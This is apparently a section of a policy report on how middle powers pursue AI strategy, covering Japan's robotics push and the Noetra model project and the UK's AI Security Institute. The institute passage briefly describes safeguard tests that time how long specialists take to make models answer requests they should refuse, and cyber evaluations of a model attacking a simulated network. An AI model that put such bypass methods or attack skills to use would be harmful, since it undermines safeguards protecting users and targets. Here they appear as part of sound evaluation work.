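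- **Share** infrastructure, research and purchasing with other countries, as the EU does. Members have to trust each other and enforce what they agree.
- **Hedge** by mixing suppliers, as Japan and Singapore do. This needs skilled staff to make the systems work together, and may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious.

Brookings proposes combining sharing with specialising, an approach it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool what needs scale, such as computing and large training runs, and each country would keep control of its own applications. They would concentrate on the critical systems for which Brookings recommends joint purchasing, because China would beat them on price elsewhere. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, would be a starting point. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over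 several years and admits that the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) recommends investing in the open software, data sets and tests that surround AI models. Governments would adapt existing open models, maintain shared tools, and favour open standards in public contracts, so that they could change supplier without rebuilding everything. Ukraine, for example, is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma for its national model. The institute accepts that open models can also create dependence, since a country that adopts one may also adopt the cloud services and chips that the model runs best on. By its figures, Chinese models recently made up 50–60% of new adoption of open models, so for many countries that dependence could be on China.

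### Where the advice conflicts

The sharpest disagreement is about whether smaller economies should try to build frontier models. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could develop competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing. Guy Ward-Jackson, lead author of the open-source paper, calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" in the Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026), because the models would fall behind within months. Leicht estimates that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years and doubts that any finance ministry would pay. He also says such a project is the only real protection if the frontier matters as much as some people fear.

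This dispute is mostly about how much a lead of a few months matters. If factories take two years to use a discovery, a country loses little by importing a slightly older model. But if the leaders can use each model to speed up research and build the next one, their advantage may keep growing, and an open-weight model that arrives months later would not close the gap. Governments have to choose before anyone has good evidence on this.

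The case for open source also conflicts with the case for bottlenecks, though their supporters seldom mention it. A bottleneck is valuable because others cannot get the same thing elsewhere. If a government publishes its best industrial data, developers everywhere can use it. That may spread useful AI faster, but the government can no longer trade access to the data. In a foreword to another Tony Blair Institute paper, Tony Blair urges countries to become indispensable in areas that include data assets. A country cannot do that with data it gives away. It could reasonably open its software tools and keep its factory data private, but it would have to decide which assets to share and which to keep.

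Brookings and Leicht disagree about how openly to use a strong position. Leicht wants governments to use their industrial strengths in negotiations. Brookings thinks that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use the chip equipment and materials they supply to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. Their positions are closer than this suggests, since Leicht has an exchange in mind more than a threat. But an offer to supply something is worth a concession only if the supplier could also refuse, so the restraint that Brookings recommends works partly because other countries know that these suppliers could refuse.

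A government can specialise while aligning with one great power or while hedging between suppliers, but it cannot fully align and hedge at once. A small budget split between a speciality, a national model and a shared data centre may not be enough for any of them.

### Objections to specialising

Frontier models may take over the niche in which a country specialises. For instance, a company that makes software for reading medical scans could lose its market if a general model learns to read them equally well. Leicht responds that comparative advantage has survived many technological changes and that the great powers, busy with their race, will not do everything themselves. This argument is reasonable for factories and machines but less so for software.

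In the earlier invented example, suppose AI lets the large country's engineers produce 1,000 robot designs a year instead of 100, while the number of models stays at 10. The large country now gives up 100 designs for each model it builds, while the small one still gives up 50, so the small country has lost its comparative advantage in robots. If the small country's engineers get the same tenfold boost, it gives up 500 designs per model and keeps its advantage. A specialist therefore needs good AI to protect its speciality, which is the strongest argument for Leicht and Ball's emphasis on adoption.

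The bottleneck may also move. In the early 1990s researchers wrote more about the multilayer perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, than about any other AI topic, but it gradually lost its lead. Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will hold the positions of TSMC and ASML in the 2030s. Countries may not be able to follow a moving bottleneck quickly. Moon and colleagues found that economies whose exports in 2007–2011 were closely related to AI-enabling goods had raised the share of such goods in their exports by 2019–2023, but found no clear evidence that these economies gained more new specialities.

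Leicht replies that better factories, robots and industrial data would be useful even if AI progress disappointed. This argument holds for broad industrial strengths but is much weaker for a bet on one type of chip or one training method, where a change in technology could leave the country with very little.

The great powers may retaliate. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage a joint effort by middle powers. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's institute for international studies, adds that the United States could make separate deals with individual countries to stop an independent group forming. Brookings suggests that members stockpile chips, buy from several suppliers and make sure their software can run elsewhere. Its plan also relies on mutual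 dependence, because American companies need parts and materials from these allies. Those preparations would help in a short dispute but much less in a long one, since stockpiled chips soon go out of date. A low-profile speciality that brings in income is less likely to provoke retaliation, but gives less protection.

Finally, governments often choose fields badly, as some of China's guidance funds did. Research on specialisation suggests starting near existing strengths, but it records where countries moved and does not show whether they earned more as a result. Zhou and colleagues also found that many robotics topics are less likely than computer vision to produce highly cited papers, so a ministry that judged success by citations might drop a field that its factories need. They advise governments to balance targeted programmes with curiosity-driven research.

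Leicht's strategy favours established industries, which he considers a political advantage because their owners and workers will support it. This is also a risk, because a declining car manufacturer has every reason to describe itself as a bottleneck, and a minister may find it hard to refuse it support. Officials can check such claims against the conditions for bargaining power by asking who else sells the product, how long a customer would need to replace it, and which foreign buyer would complain. An industry that fails this test may still deserve support for the income it brings, but the government should then judge it by its sales.

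## Japan's specialisation in robotics

Japan lacks much of what a leading chatbot developer needs, but it has a strong robot industry and many factories that use its robots. Its government has therefore concentrated on physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. This follows the usual advice to build on existing strengths, since Japan already specialises in robotics research and exports a wide range of machinery. The plan depends heavily on Noetra, a new state-backed company, and on manufacturers sharing data they have mostly kept private.

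### Robots, factories and a shrinking workforce

Japanese factories made 38% of the world's industrial robots in 2023 and exported 78% of their output, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Record 435,000 robots now working in Japan's factories* (2024). The federation repeated the 38% figure a year later in *Japan's Car Industry Has Highest Robot Installations in Five Years*. The best-known makers are Fanuc, Yaskawa Electric and Kawasaki Heavy Industries.

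Japan's share of global robot supply has been falling for years. IFR's *Robots: Japan delivers 52 percent of global supply* gives 52% for 2016, and its *Japan is World's Number One Robot Maker* gives 45% for 2020. Japan's export figures imply that its production rose from about 174,000 robots in 2020 to 206,000 in 2023, but other countries, above all China, increased theirs faster.

Members of the Japan Robot Association (JARA) took record orders of 325.4 billion yen (about $2 billion) between July and September 2026, 47% more than a year earlier, according to JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). JARA also counts machines that place components on circuit boards, which made up an eighth of the units exported that quarter but nearly half of the export value. Some of the growth therefore comes from electronics factories and is weak evidence of demand for robots that use AI.

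Demand inside Japan is weaker. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, shows that Japan installed 36,219 robots in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024 and fewer than in 2016. The United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market, and the IFR thinks a major recovery is unlikely soon. The table compares the IFR's figures for Japan and China.

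| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 44,500 | 295,000 (54% of the world total) |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 36,219 (about 6%) | 354,000 (59%) |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | About 450,000 | About 2 million |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 | 446 | 166 |

China has about 4.5 times as many robots in use as Japan, but Japan has 2.7 times as many per factory worker. The per-worker figures in the last row, from IFR's *欧州、アジア、米州におけるロボット密度の急伸長* (2026), depend heavily on how statisticians count those workers. In 2024 the IFR put China at 470, ahead of Japan. Its new, much lower figure is based on more recent data from China's statistics office.

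Labour shortages also give Japan a stronger reason than most countries to want robots. Its population aged 15 to 64 has shrunk from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million. Care homes, builders and delivery companies struggle to hire, so robots there are more likely to fill vacancies than replace workers, which makes them easier for politicians to support.

### How a robot foundation model works

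An engineer programs a conventional welding robot by recording the positions the arm should pass through, and the arm then repeats them. If a part arrives a few centimetres out of place, the arm welds in the wrong spot. A robot foundation model, which developers can adapt to many robots and tasks, instead chooses each movement based on what the robot's sensors currently detect.

Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet. It can find a screwdriver in an image and connect it with the instruction "put the screwdriver in the tray", but it has never controlled a robot. Developers then train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot arm through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint angles, the person's commands and sometimes the force on the gripper. For each recorded moment, the model predicts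 the person's next movement from the images, sensor readings and instruction, and training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the actual movements.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a well-documented early example. At each step the model produces eight numbers: three shift the robot's hand, three rotate it, one opens or closes the gripper, and one signals whether to stop. Each movement number can take one of 256 values. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, for example, neighbouring values would be about 0.8 millimetres apart. After each movement, the camera takes a new picture and the model calculates the next step, repeating this one to five times a second. Many newer models produce a short series of movements at once, which makes the motion smoother.

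Demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. In slides from July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) describes the usual remedy: training robots in simulation, where computers can generate large amounts of data, and then transferring what they have learned to real machines. Nvidia's Cosmos is a platform for this. The Cabinet Office sees the field moving from teaching robots particular actions towards teaching them how the world behaves, for example that a full cup spills when it tips. Researchers call a model that predicts such things a world model.

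### Why factory data might be an advantage

Companies anywhere can train chatbots on much the same internet text, so the developers with the most money and computers tend to win. Data on physical work are harder to get. In News On Japan's *Japan Bets on Physical AI*, Shota Imai, a professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, argues that access to such data depends on relationships with factories and machinery makers. For example, a Japanese developer might persuade a car plant to record how experienced workers fit a cable into a tight space, which an American competitor could not download from the internet.

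Japan's large stock of robots provides less useful training data than its size suggests. An arm that repeats the same weld a million times produces nearly identical records, and a model learns little after the first few. Many older robots save no camera images. The valuable data are mostly new recordings of varied work, which Chinese factories can make too. Better simulation would also reduce the value of real data, although somebody would still have to check the simulations against real factories.

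Manufacturers also have good reasons to keep their methods secret. The government is working with machinery makers, including DMG Mori and Komatsu, on common identification numbers for factory machines, so that developers can combine data from different companies. Chiang and Chan report in *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models* that the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public funding agency, has hired the AI Robot Association (AIRoA) to build a shared data platform. These projects solve the technical problem of sharing data, but a company that suspects its competitors will benefit most may still send only its least useful data.

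### The AI law and the robotics strategy

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act sets up the strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires the government to write a basic plan for AI, and asks companies to cooperate. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines. A Japanese robot maker therefore faces much less legal risk from the AI law at home than from the EU's AI Act if it sells there, although ordinary machine safety rules apply in both places.

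The cabinet adopted the basic plan in December 2025. The AI robotics strategy followed in March 2026, with 16 target fields. Ministries revised the strategy in May, and the government presented the new version on 30 June. It added medicine and a combined field of restaurants and food manufacturing, bringing the total to 18. The fields also include shipbuilding, care, farming, police work and defence.

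*ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), an outline by a council of the ministries involved, sets a target of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. It also aims for 20 trillion yen ($122 billion), or a third, of a projected 60 trillion yen world market, which would make Japan a "third pole" beside the United States and China. The strategy relies on a feedback loop in which working robots produce data that improve the models, better models make robots cheaper and more capable, and more customers then buy them.

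The target of ten million robots over about 14 years means roughly 700,000 a year, more than the number of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. It probably includes much simpler machines, such as floor cleaners and delivery carts, and its difficulty depends on which of them officials decide to count. The accompanying policy package starts with modest tasks, including inspection, carrying, cleaning and stacking goods on pallets. It also subsidises factories that make motors, sensors and reducers (the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement of a joint).

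The government hopes to attract even more private money through a 14-year growth strategy announced in June, which aims for 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) of public and private investment in 17 sectors, including physical AI. As with other announced totals, most of the money would have to come from outside the government.

### Noetra's money, owners and timetable

The most expensive part of the plan is a Japanese foundation model. On 30 June 2026 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave the project to Noetra and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public laboratory. NEDO had picked them from 15 proposals, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today. Noetra will build and supply the model, while AIST does longer-term research with the Canadian institute Mila and universities including Cambridge, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon.

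The government's ceiling of 1 trillion yen over five years covers only this project, and subsidies for chip factories, for example, are separate. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, reports a first payment of 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. That is about $2.4 billion, or 0.3% of what the four largest American spenders expect to invest in 2026. If the ceiling holds, payments in the remaining four years can average only about 153 billion yen, so Noetra cannot count on public money to pay for steadily larger training runs.

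Officials will review the project every year and decide whether to continue it. METI plans to reset the performance targets each fiscal year, using the tests that are standard internationally at the time. The field changes so fast that a target fixed in 2026 would soon be out of date. But METI also chose the project, and it could use the yearly reset to make the targets easier. Publishing each target well before the review would help outsiders check for this.

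SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are Noetra's core owners, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in all, many of them manufacturers. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) lays out three stages:

- **From fiscal 2026:** a reasoning model that handles Japanese well and follows instructions.
- **By fiscal 2028:** a model that processes text, images, video and audio together.
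- **Towards fiscal 2030:** "Real-world Native AI", which can deal with space and the physical properties of objects.

Noetra will first use computers that Japanese providers already run. Its own cluster will have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips and use 140 megawatts, about a seventh as much power as OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi. The chips are two generations newer than the H100, so the cluster should be considerably more powerful than one of the EU's medium-sized gigafactories on its opening day. But construction begins in April 2027 and the cluster should start running in June 2028, which leaves at most ten months to use it for the fiscal 2028 model.

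The timetable also puts the part that matters most for robots last, in fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. American and Chinese companies already sell robots that run general models. AIRoA may fill some of the gap, since it plans to release a test version of an open-source robot model around June 2027.

Noetra will release its trained weights within Japan while the project is still running, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. This falls between open sharing and keeping data as a bargaining asset, since Japan shares the results at home and does not promise them to anyone else. This arrangement will be hard to maintain, because if 44 investors and many other companies have the weights, a copy will probably leave the country eventually.

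### The aim of third place

In late November 2026 the government told members of the ruling party that Japan would declare its aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), from the Jiji news agency, reports that the aim will appear in revised versions of Japan's three main national security documents. The government's outline promises heavy investment in physical AI and automated driving, less reliance on foreign AI, and a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries. The government intended to finish the documents by the end of the year, so the wording could still change.

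Japan was not among the leading countries on Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025. Even if it rose to third place in AI, it could still have nothing that other countries depend on.

Robots themselves give Japan limited bargaining power. A carmaker that lost access to Fanuc could keep running its existing arms for years and buy new ones from Kuka, a Chinese-owned German company, or from dozens of Chinese companies. Engineers would have to rewrite programs and retrain staff, but changing brands rarely stops production.

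Robot parts are more promising. The Japanese company Nabtesco claims about 60% of the world market for the precision reducers used in the joints of medium and large industrial robots. A robot maker that lost such a supplier would have to redesign and retest its machines. But Chinese manufacturers are working hard to develop their own reducers, so the subsidies for components may strengthen Japan's bargaining position more than a foundation model would.

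### Whether Japan needs its own model

Daisuke Ono, who runs the Tokyo start-up Donut Robotics, doubts that Japan needs to build a large model from scratch. He told News On Japan that companies could adapt open-source models, or models from large Western developers, for Japanese factories. Japan's advantage would come at the final stage, in safety, specialist knowledge and data from the factory floor. This would cost far less than Noetra and produce something useful sooner.

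NEDO gives two arguments for a domestic model. Japanese developers now build their specialised models on foreign ones, which NEDO expects to increase the country's deficit in digital services. NEDO also wants factories to be able to use AI in the long term while protecting their data. The data argument is weaker than it seems, because a factory can also protect its data by running a foreign open-weight model itself. A better argument is that foreign developers may not design their next models for welding and assembly.

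Noetra is therefore best understood as insurance and as a way to train Japanese engineers, so it could be worthwhile even if its models never match the best foreign ones. The case for it would be stronger if it started from an existing open model and spent the savings on robot data.

Noetra will not make Japan independent, because Nvidia will supply the cluster's processors and networking, as well as several ready-made models and software tools, according to IT-Online's *Japan, Nvidia launch world’s first national AI infrastructure* (2026). The project is most exposed to US sales restrictions before June 2028. If restrictions came later, Noetra could keep using the chips it had, at least until they became outdated. Japan has signed Washington's Pax Silica declaration, which makes restrictions less likely.

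A less visible form of dependence may matter more. Fanuc, Yaskawa, Kawasaki, Hitachi, Sony and others intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition to help build open models for physical AI, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026). They will get better tools sooner than if they built their own. But if their expertise goes into models that anyone can download and that run best on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia and foreign competitors could gain much of the benefit of Japanese factory knowledge.

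### Chinese scale and Chinese bodies

Chinese robot makers sold 195,000 industrial robots in their own country in 2025, almost as many as Japan's factories made for the whole world in 2023. The Chinese companies can spread the cost of designs and tools over a large home market. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's new five-year plan places robots at the centre of industrial policy and directs AI research towards physical uses, so Japan's strategy is no longer unusual.

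Foreign makers' share of the Chinese market rose from 43% to 45% in 2025, and their sales there grew by about a quarter. JARA lists China among the main destinations for Japanese exports. The income is welcome, but some of Japan's best customers are in the country whose government most wants to replace Japanese robots.

Japan is further behind in humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. A table in the Cabinet Office's slides lists nine prominent models, of which five are American, three Chinese, one Norwegian and none Japanese. Price is part of the reason. Unitree, one of the Chinese companies in the table, launched its G1 at about $16,000 in 2024, less than many ordinary industrial robots cost once installed.

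The Japanese start-up Donut Robotics develops the AI for its humanoid, Cinnamon 2, but a Chinese manufacturer produces the hardware, which Donut assembles in Japan. This arrangement is sensible for a start-up that wants to begin leasing robots by the end of 2026, but it is awkward for the national strategy, because the government's case rests on Japan's skill in making machines. The subsidies for motors, reducers and sensors are meant to reduce this reliance on foreign hardware, though they would have to lower costs a great deal.

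### Robots outside demonstrations

AFP's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) notes that AI robots still have limited uses and perform poorly in everyday settings relative to the money companies have invested in them. Small errors accumulate, so a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step it still fails about one task in 50, which would stop a busy assembly line many times a day. A robot's mistakes are also harder to correct than a chatbot's bad answers, because the robot may have dropped the part or hurt somebody.

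Ono expects security patrols to become practical before factory work, because a patrol robot can be useful while a person still supervises it. If he is right, the earliest data will come from corridors and car parks, and Japan's factories, its supposed advantage, will provide data later. Robots in use generate data that can improve the next models, but low reliability also weakens this cycle at the start, because few companies will buy robots merely to help train the next version.

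### Earlier Japanese programmes

Japan has tried to lead in AI before. In 1982 METI's predecessor started the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year effort to build machines that reasoned from stored facts and rules. It cost about 54 billion yen. The researchers designed special parallel computers, but ordinary workstations became fast and cheap in the meantime. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free because few companies wanted to buy it.

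The government's 2015 robot strategy is a closer precedent. It aimed to double the market for factory robots and increase the market for robots in other sectors twentyfold by 2020, but Japan missed both goals. Two of Noetra's core owners have also had disappointments with robots. Honda introduced its walking robot ASIMO in 2000 and retired it without selling it as a product, and SoftBank stopped making its talking robot Pepper in 2020 after about 27,000 units.

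An earlier programme succeeded. From 1976 to 1980, five Japanese electronics companies and the government shared research on making denser chips, and Japanese companies went on to lead the world in memory chips during the 1980s. The companies were improving a product they already sold to customers who wanted more of it, whereas the Fifth Generation researchers were trying to create both a product and the demand for it.

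Noetra has something in common with each. Its investors include manufacturers that could use its models, and it follows the same general approach as foreign developers, so a change in technology is less likely to leave it with a unique machine that is no longer useful. But its customers have not promised to buy anything, and demand for robots in Japan's factories fell last year. Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run the company, calls it a last chance for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). The government can use the yearly reviews to stop early if the work goes badly. The first reviews, though, will have to be based on a language and reasoning model, in the field where Japan is weakest, years before anyone can test whether Noetra's approach produces better robots.

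## The United Kingdom's specialisation in ethics research and model testing

The United Kingdom has chosen to specialise in evaluating AI that other countries build, work that has few paying customers, whereas Japan's strategy builds on machines that its companies already sell. The UK started with ethics questions, such as whether an algorithm treats people fairly and who is responsible for its mistakes. Since 2023 the government has put more effort into testing the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which does this testing, has more money than any similar government body but no legal right to access models.

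### The first attempt, in ethics

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Its members thought Britain could not match American or Chinese investment and should instead lead the world in the ethical development of AI. They believed its universities, legal system and public institutions suited it to this role. They proposed a code of five principles, including that AI should be intelligible and fair, and that nobody should give it the power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They also wanted the government to hold a global summit on ethical AI in London by the end of 2019, but the summit never took place.

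The UK government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in November 2017, and it began advising ministers in 2018. Charities and private donors funded other institutions. The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. Cambridge had opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016 with £10 million from a British trust. Oxford founded its Institute for Ethics in AI with part of a £150 million gift from the American investor Stephen Schwarzman.

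CDEI's main work was a review of bias in algorithms, published in November 2020, which covered hiring, lending, policing and local government. Bias can enter a system without anyone intending it. If past managers preferred men, a hiring tool that learns from their decisions will prefer men too, and deleting each applicant's sex may not help, because schools and hobbies can partly reveal it. CDEI recommended requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms that significantly influence decisions about people.

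But CDEI could only advise. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced the cancellation of exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, largely kept their teachers' grades. The government abandoned the algorithm within days. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired CDEI, so a lack of contact with ethics experts does not explain the failure.

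### From ethics to safety and security

Before 2023, British ministers relied on existing regulators, who dealt with how organisations used AI but not how it was developed. ChatGPT drew attention to the models themselves. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government set up a £100 million taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

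According to its list of early posts, the AI Security Institute had by February 2024 recruited 23 researchers in about four months and started testing models before their release. That same month the government renamed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, after letting the centre's independent advisory board lapse.

In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI. That July, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, to put defence and national security first.

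The research changed less than the new name suggests. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle said the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute also kept some questions that an ethics body might have asked. Its research areas include human influence, which covers how AI might change people's views and reduce their autonomy. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when a user asks.

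### What the change gained and lost

Model testing brought Britain expertise and money that its ethics bodies never had. Security is also easier to test than fairness, because a model either breaks into a practice computer or fails to, while researchers must choose a definition of fairness before they can measure it. If two groups of borrowers repay their loans at different rates, a lending tool can approve equal shares of both groups or give scores that mean the same risk in both, but generally not both. Choosing between these is a political decision, and ministers may find it easier to fund research that doesn't require one.

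The UK no longer has a public body whose job is to examine ordinary AI from the point of view of the people it affects, but the problems remain. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found unequal results by age, disability and nationality in a system that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. AISI's tests for cyber and biological risks would not have revealed this. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators can act on such cases, but they have many other duties. The Ada Lovelace Institute still studies such cases, but as a charity it cannot demand documents.

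CDEI had no power to compel anyone either, so the loss was mainly one of attention. Some of its work also survived. In 2021 it published a plan for an "AI assurance" industry, which would independently check that AI systems do what their makers claim, and the government is still trying to build that industry.

### How the institute tests a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets £66 million a year, roughly what the four largest American AI spenders invest every hour. It has more than 100 technical staff, gives out over £15 million in research grants and has priority access to the government's AI supercomputers. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

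A developer that has a voluntary agreement with AISI lets its staff use a new model, usually some weeks or days before release. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers. AISI may also get a version without some of the usual safeguards, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got past them. The tests take several forms:

- **Question sets** measure knowledge, for example of chemistry, and are cheap to repeat on each new model.
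- **Agent tasks** give the model tools and a goal inside a sealed computer environment. In a typical cyber task the model has to find a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by exploiting a weakness.
- **Safeguard tests** measure how long specialists take to make the model answer requests that it should refuse.
- **Human studies** compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

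AISI runs many of the automated tests on Inspect, its own free software. A researcher supplies the problems, the tools the model may use and a scoring method, and Inspect runs the model and records each step. Safety bodies in other countries, including the United States, also use Inspect, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

The developer sees the results first and can fix weaknesses before release. AISI also briefs British departments and allied governments. The public sees only some of the results, often just a summary, because details could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. AISI does not certify models as safe, and a developer can release a model regardless of the results.

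By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In December 2025 AISI summarised its first two years of testing. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, and one model had completed an expert-level task for the first time (CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*).

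### The Mythos evaluation

AISI's best-known evaluation, published in April 2026, covered Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber skills. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model had been able to do a year earlier.

AISI also had Mythos attempt a simulated attack on a company's network. The simulation has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

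With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into. But the test could also understate the danger. That July, AISI argued that tests using little computing power can make a model look safer than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker who uses more computing power than the tester may get further.

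British ministers responded to the Mythos finding the same week by sending business leaders an open letter about AI-assisted attacks (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). Other governments also noticed, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

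### What the institute cannot compel

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced it. The King's Speech in May 2026 listed 37 planned bills but did not mention further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). Testing therefore remains voluntary. In 2024 the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach, which put no new legal duties on them.

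The weakness of a voluntary system became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and did not give it to AISI. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted time to secure American systems first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told MPs that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

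Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That count seems to start with the Politico report, so AISI waited longer for Anthropic's newest model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how permanent any such outcome is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

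Open-weight models are an exception, since AISI can download them like anyone else. It did not need the cooperation of Moonshot or the US government to assess Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July. But AISI gets these models only when they are released, at the same time as criminals do, which is too late for developers to fix a weakness before release.

AISI's accountability is also weak. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee of MPs had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting with AISI. AISI has reasons to be discreet because it depends on companies' trust, but Parliament cannot easily judge whether £66 million a year is well spent if it struggles to arrange a meeting.

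### The rest of British strategy

Model testing is a small part of Britain's AI policy. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, has 50 recommendations on computing, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker" as well as a buyer. The government agreed to increase publicly owned AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create AI Growth Zones, where data-centre builders get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. It has announced five of these zones.

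The UK's largest public AI supercomputer so far is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. A medium gigafactory in the EU must have at least about five times as many chips when it opens. Isambard-AI is useful for university research and AISI's experiments, but far too small to train a frontier model.

A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Of this, £500 million is to buy shares in British AI companies and £1.1 billion is for a hardware plan. The plan includes a £150 million promise to buy chips from British companies, according to TLT (2026). The promise works like EuroHPC's commitment to buy computing time. In November the government's Sovereign AI fund invested in Fractile, a British company that designs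 AI chips.

These sums may create some good companies, but they will not end Britain's dependence on American ones. Google owns DeepMind, Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, and much of the private data-centre investment comes from American cloud companies, including Microsoft. Clifford has also taken a senior role at the American company Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the government agency for high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers what conflict-of-interest checks they had made before agreeing that he could hold both posts.

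Some analysts would spend less on hardware and more on adoption. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues for adoption in much the same way as Leicht and Ball, with Britain and Canada in mind, but it treats safety as part of industrial strategy because people will not accept AI in a hospital unless they trust it. Assurance would therefore be useful in Britain even if foreign developers ignored AISI. However, it would require testing particular products in use, and AISI mostly tests general models before release.

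### The October 2026 plans on incident reporting

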